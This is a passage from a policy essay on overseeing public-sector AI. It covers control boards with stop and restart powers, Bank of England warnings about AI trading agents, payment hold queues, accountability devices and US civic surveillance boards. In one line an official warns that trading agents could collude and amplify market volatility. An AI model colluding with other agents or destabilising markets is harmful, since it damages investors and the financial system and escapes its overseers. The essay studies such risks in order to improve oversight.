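The two arrangements can work together if they cover different decisions. The body would set limits on what the software may do and decide on restarts. One named manager would be responsible for giving the body honest figures, keeping the fallback ready and carrying out the body's orders. The manager should always be able to stop the system without a vote. A restart should also require the manager's signature, so that no manager has to answer for restarting a system they thought unsafe. An overcautious manager could then keep a useful system off, but would have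 to give the body written reasons.

Regulators would still have less power over the body's outside members. They could fine the manager, but the regime would not normally cover a resident or an academic with a vote. It would also remain unclear how members of a group share responsibility.

### What officials expect from AI agents

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned that trading models might learn to profit from market stress and so act in ways that made it more likely. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together regulators from major economies, found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data.

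In January 2026 the Treasury Committee concluded that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury weren't doing enough to manage the risks. The Bank denied taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was simulating how AI agents might herd, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Herding means that many agents buy or sell together because they respond alike to the same news.

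Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, came closest to proposing a new stop power. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches to "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She didn't say who would operate them. She also said expecting a human in the loop for every agent's action was unlikely to be realistic.

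A switch that halted only AI agents would let other trading continue. EU rules already require firms to mark each order with the algorithm that generated it, so a regulator could in principle block orders from registered AI agents. But if those agents were also doing much of the buying, blocking them could make prices fall faster. The simulations that the Bank runs with its German counterpart and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements might be a good way to test this before anyone builds the switch.

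By autumn, officials had decided to use existing rules for now. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote in September that "establishing credible points of intervention" should come before regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's chief executive told MPs in October that he was not asking for new powers over AI. The FCA will, however, extend its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses.

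In November, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, also stopped short of asking for new regulation, although he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

The FSB consulted in June on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes twelve practices, which cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. The FSB can't enforce them, so enforcement depends on national regulators.

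How urgent this is depends on how much freedom firms give their agents. The Bank and FCA's latest survey, published in October 2026, had full responses from 105 firms. According to Legal 500, 80 per cent had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Business Quarter reports that 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy and 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The firms that responded may not be typical of the sector.

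Supervision of suppliers is weaker. Outside companies provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rated highly material. For those systems, 81 per cent of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms. If a bank learns of a fault only from its vendor, it may be slow to use its own switch, however well designed.

Problems with credit develop more slowly. The EU's AI Act lists software that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts software that detects financial fraud. Stopping a lending model usually means applicants wait for a person to decide, and most can manage a few days' delay. Leaving a biased model running may do more harm. That harm won't show in market prices, so a control body would have to compare refusals and defaults across groups of applicants to detect it.

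### Payments already sent

AI agents are also starting to make payments. Breeden noted in June that agents had so far mostly recommended purchases and left people to complete them, but that technology companies and payment firms were working to automate that step too. In November the Financial Policy Committee considered agents acting for consumers and found unresolved questions about accountability, liability and compensation when their transactions go wrong. Business Quarter reports that some banks have restricted outside companies' automated access to customers' accounts. A bank will struggle to stop a faulty agent if it can't tell the agent's payments from the customer's own.

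Stopping the agent doesn't recover money it has already sent. In Britain a customer generally can't revoke an immediate payment order once the bank has received it, and most transfers between accounts arrive within seconds. The bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but the recipient may already have spent it. Payments work this way because a shop couldn't safely release goods if the buyer could take the money back afterwards.

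If a payment is scheduled for a later day, the customer can usually cancel it until the end of the previous business day. British banks may also hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tricked the payer. This rule might help when a fraudster deceives an agent, but it wasn't written for an agent that simply makes a mistake.

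An operator can create its own period for second thoughts by holding payments in a queue. If an agent sends *r* pounds a minute, someone stops it after *t* minutes, and each payment waits *h* minutes before release, the amount beyond recall is

*L* = *r* × max(0, *t* − *h*)

Suppose a city's agent pays suppliers £2,000 a minute and develops a fault. If payments go out immediately and staff notice after 20 minutes, £40,000 has gone. If each payment waits in a queue for 30 minutes first, staff can cancel all of it. If they take 45 minutes to notice, the £30,000 from the first 15 minutes has gone, but they can still cancel the other £60,000.

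The stop has to freeze the payment queue as well as the agent, or payments already waiting will still go out. A long hold would delay urgent payments, so the operator could apply it only to large amounts and new payees. As Gulf News points out, software that reviews invoices doesn't need permission to release money or change a supplier's bank details. A person could approve those actions, with a second approval above a fixed amount.

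Before restarting the agent, staff should settle which payments went through, or it may make some of them twice.

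## How the body answers to the public

The invented ambulance board publishes its votes and, twice a year, reports to the city council, but its charter doesn't require any member to answer questions about a report. This falls short of the definition in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), under which a relationship is accountable when an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

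Publishing documents fails this test because nobody in particular has to examine them. Consultation fails too, because residents state their preferences before a decision and officials need not justify anything afterwards. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it officials are only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as having to explain a failure in front of television cameras. Someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, most auditors have no power to punish, but they can report to a parliament that does.

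The ambulance board would pass if its charter also required members to attend council hearings and answer questions. The council could already respond to a bad answer by declining to reappoint a member or amending the ordinance.

The table applies the test to the devices a city might use, listed in the order the city would need them. The division of powers is a suggestion for the ambulance board, and state law may limit it.

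| Device | Who can compel information | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Public approval | Council, before it votes | Council, by refusing |
| Register of systems | Anyone can read it, but nobody can demand more | Council, if an entry is missing or false |
| Impact assessment | Board and council | Council, by refusing approval |
| Notice to callers | The caller, for the record of the call | The board, if it upholds a complaint |
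| Logs | Board, under the ordinance and the supplier's contract | Board, by restricting the system; city, through contract penalties |
| Report on an emergency action | Council | Council |
| Independent investigation | Investigator, if the law allows summonses | Council or prosecutor, acting on the findings |
| Audit | City auditor | Council |
| Public hearing | Council | Council, through the budget or the ordinance |
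| Lawsuit | Judge | Judge |
| Removal of a member | Council | Council |

These forums will want different things. After an emergency stop, a judge would ask whether the duty officer had the authority, an auditor what the extra call-takers cost, and a medical disciplinary panel whether the physician on the board acted competently. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The board can reduce the work by keeping one factual record that every forum uses, but it can't make the forums agree.

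### Before the system goes live

Oakland, California, requires its departments to get public approval before they buy surveillance technology. A draft of the rules (City of Oakland, 2017) required a department to get the council's approval after a public hearing. A Privacy Advisory Commission would review the proposal first, but the department could take it to the council even if the commission objected or did nothing.

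Approval in advance is mostly policy-making, which Bovens separates from accountability. But he counts a veto as a consequence, so a police chief who has to justify a purchase to a council that can refuse it is already answering to a forum.

Registers of AI systems are a weaker form of accountability because nobody has to defend an entry, but they let a council ask about systems it may not otherwise know about. Amsterdam and Helsinki put public lists of their municipal AI systems online in 2020. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of many high-risk systems, though entries for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

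An impact assessment is a written account of whom a system might harm and what the operator will do about it. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effect of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, and to report the results to a regulator. The requirement covers dispatch software but exempts AI used as a safety component in power grids and road traffic.

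The operator assesses its own system, so it has a reason to play down the risks. Even a frank warning may have no effect, as with Seattle's 2019 memo on bias. A control body should therefore have to answer each warning in writing before it votes. If the system later causes a predicted harm, the council can ask why the body's answer was wrong.

### While it is running

Seattle's fire department did not tell callers that AI was involved in their calls. The city could send callers a text message afterwards explaining what the software had recommended and how to complain, since a notice at the start of an emergency call would waste time. Without that message, a patient who waited four hours for an ambulance would have no reason to ask about the software.

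The right to an explanation should not depend on whether a person confirmed the output. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights in EU data-protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". An operator can avoid the duties that come with those rights by adding a person to the process, even if that person changes nothing.

Logs can show what a system did, but somebody has to read them. Police in Mountain View, California, used automatic number-plate cameras from Flock Safety. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) recounts that Flock had silently switched on a statewide search feature on 29 of the city's 30 cameras. Over more than a year, about 250 Californian agencies ran some 600,000 unauthorised searches. Flock had also enabled a setting that let federal agencies see the data, in violation of state law.

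The police chief shut down all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026, saying he no longer had confidence in the supplier. Twenty-two days later, the council voted unanimously to end the contract. This is close to the arrangement proposed for the ambulance board, and it worked once someone had noticed the problem. A weekly count of searches by outside agencies would probably have revealed the problem much earlier.

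Neighbouring Berkeley put more of the risk on the supplier. A presentation from the City of Berkeley (2026) describes negotiated terms with Flock that include financial penalties for data breaches and unauthorised disclosures, modelled on terms that Oakland approved in December 2025. The city would own all the data, even after the contract ended. Penalties give a supplier a reason to protect the data, but the city can claim them only if it learns of a breach.

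### After something goes wrong

The body should publish a report after each emergency stop and after any longer suspension, such as the 30-day civic hold Mushkani proposes. The ambulance board might publish a short account within three days and a full one within thirty. The report should cover what the duty officer knew at the time, and who confirmed the stop and when. It should also cover what happened to callers under the fallback, because omitting this would hide any harm the stop caused.

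The board will get most of its facts from the operator, which may omit important ones. Cruise's first reports to its federal regulator, for example, left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The board should therefore receive the logs directly, so that it can compare them with the operator's account.

If someone has died, or the board's own decision is in question, the investigator must come from outside both the board and the operator. The investigator needs the power to summon witnesses and demand documents. A city's ordinance may not apply to a supplier in another country, so the contract should oblige the supplier to cooperate. Investigators can usually only recommend changes; in Texas, the legislature had to remove the power companies from ERCOT's board.

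An audit duty needs a consequence that takes effect without a further vote. Oakland's police adopted a policy on number-plate readers in 2016 that, according to a later lawsuit, required them to audit how the readers were used. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) reports that the department admitted five years later that nobody had completed an audit for 2016, 2017 or 2018. A city could require the cameras to be switched off if the auditor hasn't filed a report by a fixed date. Switching off ambulance software might do harm, so a missed audit could instead block updates and expansion to new districts.

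Anyone can sue to enforce Oakland's surveillance ordinance. This right matters most when a council has lost interest, because residents don't need the council's permission to go to court. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and a city can't always offer this right, since state law may protect an operator from lawsuits, as it protected ERCOT.

Removing a member is the most direct sanction and the easiest to misuse. In San Francisco, the mayor's office had appointees sign resignation letters in advance, although the city's charter allowed removal only for good cause and with the approval of two other bodies. The mayor's aide told a hearing that the charter's process was too long and difficult and that the letters were for serious misconduct, according to 48 Hills (2022). One commissioner called them an "end run around the City Charter". Members are unlikely to vote against a system the mayor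 favours if the mayor already holds their signed resignations.

Declining to reappoint someone has much the same effect as removing them and usually needs no stated cause. Oakland North's *City Council accused of undermining police commission* (2025) describes how the council refused to reappoint two police commissioners whom a selection panel had twice backed unanimously. Some council members had concerns about the selection process, so the refusal may have been justified. Members of a control body could instead serve one longer, non-renewable term, which would remove the threat. The council would then lose its mildest sanction and have to rely on removal for misconduct.

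### What can stay secret, and for how long

Suppose the ambulance board stops its software because someone has found a way to flood it with false calls. Publishing the method before the supplier has repaired the fault would invite more attacks. Patients' records need to stay confidential for much longer. A supplier's wish to avoid embarrassment does not justify secrecy, and neither should a term in its contract. The City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance* bars the city from signing non-disclosure agreements and protects whistleblowers.

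Information that the public can't yet see can still go to someone able to judge it. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, told The Oaklandside that civilians should not have access to raw police data but need full-time staff who do. He doubted the model could work without an inspector general. An inspector general could check a published summary against the logs and report any discrepancy to the council in a closed session.

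The board should still announce within a day that it has stopped the system, and give the general reason. It should also set a release date for whatever it withholds, because temporary secrets easily become permanent without one. The American government had still not published its June 2026 directive against Fable 5 when Perez wrote about it that October. Ninety days would be a reasonable starting point, since security researchers often give a company that long to repair a flaw before they publish it. Only the inspector general should be able to extend the period, because the board and the supplier may both prefer silence.

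### Who is responsible for a shared decision

Suppose the ambulance board votes three to two to keep faulty software running, and a patient dies. Each member can say that no single vote decided the matter, and the operator can say it was following the board. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*, a name from Dennis Thompson's 1980 paper on the moral responsibility of public officials.

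Bovens lists four ways a forum can respond. It can hold the organisation responsible, in which case the city pays compensation but no member has to suffer for a bad decision. It can hold the person at the top responsible, which is quick but unfair to a chair who voted against the decision. It can hold every member responsible for the whole decision, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt, though he accepts that it may suit small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by what they did. This is the fairest way, but it is possible only if someone has recorded who did what.

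A control body should at least record how each member votes. Minutes from the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026), for example, list each commissioner's vote by name, next to the finding that a technology's benefits outweighed its costs. The votes don't explain why a member accepted that finding, so members of a control body should also give their reasons in a sentence or two, and anyone who disagrees should be able to publish a dissent. In the case of the dead patient, the two dissenters could then show that they had seen the danger, and the other three would have to explain why they discounted it.

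Recording votes by name can make board members too cautious. People rarely blame a member for keeping a system off, so a nervous member may oppose every restart. The reasons members give for their votes should therefore cover the harm of waiting as well as the harm of acting.

Giving each member a separate duty makes questioning even easier. On the ambulance board, the engineer could answer for test results, the physician for patient outcomes, the operations manager for the fallback and the resident for complaints. If the fallback failed because nobody had practised using it, the council would know whom to ask. But the other four members might then stop checking the fallback, so each member's vote should still count as a judgement on the whole decision.

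A named chair means the council always has someone to question. The chair has to appear at hearings and explain the board's decisions, even those he or she opposed. Any penalty should still depend on what each member knew and did.

### Green's case against human oversight

Governments often promise that a person will check what an algorithm recommends. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies, including laws and guidance documents, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress the official's discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches fail because people can't reliably check algorithms. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and improve only somewhat with training.

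He also argues that promising a human check makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial-recognition software produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, but his department had chosen to use the software, and he had admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green wants to replace this promise with institutional oversight in two stages. The agency first has to justify using the algorithm. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If it wants people and software to work together, it must show by experiment that people decide better with the software than without it. Developers would run these experiments on ordinary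 people in a laboratory, then on the staff who would use the tool, and the agency would keep monitoring after launch. The agency then submits its justification to the public or an elected body for approval. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which has required council approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

The Copenhagen trial of cardiac-arrest alerts shows why he wants experiments that test people and software together. An agency that reported only the software's accuracy would have made the alerts look much more useful than they were.

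Green's criticism concerns a person who judges each output as it appears, so it doesn't apply directly to a board that sets limits and approves restarts. But his point about false reassurance does apply, because a respected board that approves software it doesn't understand gives the supplier a better defence than a single dispatcher could.

Green's evidence also applies less to stopping a whole system. Gaube and colleagues separate three levels of effective human oversight: taking over when the AI fails, spotting its errors, and working with it to get better results than either human or AI could alone. Most of Green's criticism concerns the last two. London's ambulance staff managed the first when they switched to paper in November 1992, although they had practised doing so.

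A tougher objection is that Green would keep decisions with people until the software is proven, even though people may make worse decisions than the software. A city that waits for laboratory studies may leave callers in a queue that software could shorten. Green partly allows for this by letting a trustworthy algorithm handle most of a decision that needs little discretion. New Orleans's question about whether a caller is reporting a known crash might qualify. The studies would still be expensive for a small city, though several cities buying the same product could share them.

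The second stage depends on elected politicians, who may approve a system whose harms fall on people with few votes. Green's bans are meant to prevent the worst cases, but somebody has to decide what to ban. He also admits that robust public participation is still an unsolved problem.

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a workshop in Montreal where residents compared images of public spaces from two versions of an AI model, one of them adjusted to local preferences. Out of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the adjusted version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. A city could truthfully announce either that 70 per cent of non-neutral judgements favoured the adjusted version or that two-thirds of all judgements did not. In another of Mushkani's studies, discussion brought residents closer together on some criteria but left disagreements on others. He wants cities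 to keep logs of such disagreements instead of averaging them out.

He also proposes periodic *recommissioning*, in which a city reviews an AI system again after it enters service. This would help because Green's two stages both end before launch. A council might approve version 4.2 of the ambulance software after a careful hearing and never look at version 5. With recommissioning, the control body would handle updates between reviews, and the council would have to renew its approval every few years.

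### Boards that could only advise

The boards described here that had outside or public members could only advise, so none of them was a control body. Their experience is still the closest guide to what happens when residents and outside experts review public software.

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has the longest record. The city created it in January 2016, after protests against a plan to link police cameras and other sensors across Oakland. Its nine volunteers review surveillance technology before a department buys it and check how departments use what they already have. Some of this technology, such as number-plate readers, uses AI.

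The commission had considerable early influence. At its second meeting, a police official first publicly described devices that the department had used since 2006 to locate mobile phones. The commission drafted a policy requiring warrants, and the council adopted it. The commission's inquiry into a 2017 immigration raid uncovered a little-known agreement with federal immigration officers, which the council then ended. Oakland banned facial recognition in 2019. The City of Oakland's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) extended the ban to biometric surveillance and predictive policing.

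Oversight of the number-plate readers went worse. Hofer had been asking for records since 2019, and the police told him to file a public-records request, although he chaired an official city body. In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. A council committee instead told the police to hand over the records. The reports they supplied covered only two years and revealed that the FBI had unrestricted access to the data. The department had also kept scans for two years, when its own policy allowed six months. Hofer sued the city that September as a private citizen.

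The city's privacy officer blamed misunderstandings rather than obstruction, and he may be right. Either way, the commission had no lawyer or investigator of its own, and the one city employee who supported it also had other work. Seattle, by comparison, had 18 privacy staff at the time. One commissioner, Reem Suleiman, asked what good the commission was if it had to judge on incomplete information.

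In October 2025 the commission voted four to two against a police plan to expand the Flock cameras. According to Local News Matters, Hofer and another commissioner, Sean Everhart, resigned to protest the commission's and council's growing emphasis on mass surveillance. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025) reports that Hofer sued the city again in November.

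The council approved the contract in December by seven votes to one, after hearing 145 speakers. Piedmont Exedra reports a cost of $2.25 million over two years for 290 plate-reading cameras and 40 new cameras that can pan and zoom. Supporters said the cameras would protect immigrant-owned businesses, while opponents feared that federal agents would use the data to find immigrants. The council added limits on data-sharing and required five independent audits. The objections therefore seem to have changed the terms of the purchase, though public opposition and two council members' amendments also played a part.

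The Oakland vote met Green's requirement of approval by an elected body, though the specialist reviewers had advised against the outcome. I don't think this shows the process failed. The council heard the case against the cameras and voted in public, and voters can hold its members accountable at an election. The process did fail in 2021, when the commission could not get the facts.

Berkeley's Police Accountability Board has had similar trouble. Under the City of Berkeley's surveillance law, the city manager can proceed with a policy even if the advisory board objects or doesn't respond. Two long-serving members resigned in January 2026, leaving four people on a board of nine, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Police oversight board members resign* (2026). In a statement quoted in a City of Berkeley press release (2026), they accepted that an advisory body would sometimes lose, but objected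 to receiving information late and to the reversal of policies that officials had already agreed. Their resignations drew attention to the problem but also removed two of the people best placed to pursue it.

West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham, has had a data ethics committee since 2019. Its outside members review the force's predictive tools and publish their advice, but the chief constable decides. In 2020 the committee unanimously refused to support a tool meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. According to press reports at the time, the developers had claimed accuracy of up to 75 per cent, then found a coding error and cut the figure to below 20 per cent. Development of that version stopped. The committee's advice was easy to accept because the tool plainly didn't work. Advice against a useful but intrusive tool would be a better test of the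 committee's influence.

New York City's task force on automated decisions achieved the least. Its job under a 2018 law was to recommend how the city should handle such systems, but the law did not oblige agencies to follow its recommendations or to disclose proprietary information. In April 2019 two members complained to the city council that officials had not told them which systems the city used. The final report that November made general recommendations and did not assess individual systems. A later law required agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, which would have been a much better starting point.

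There is little research on whether bodies like these make anyone safer. Marion Oswald, the legal scholar who chaired the West Midlands committee, has written about it as a model for other forces. She knows it well but has an obvious stake in it. A count of accepted recommendations would be misleading, since a committee that asked for little would score highly. It would be more useful to compare how quickly operators disclosed faults, and how many promised audits they completed, before and after cities set up such a body.
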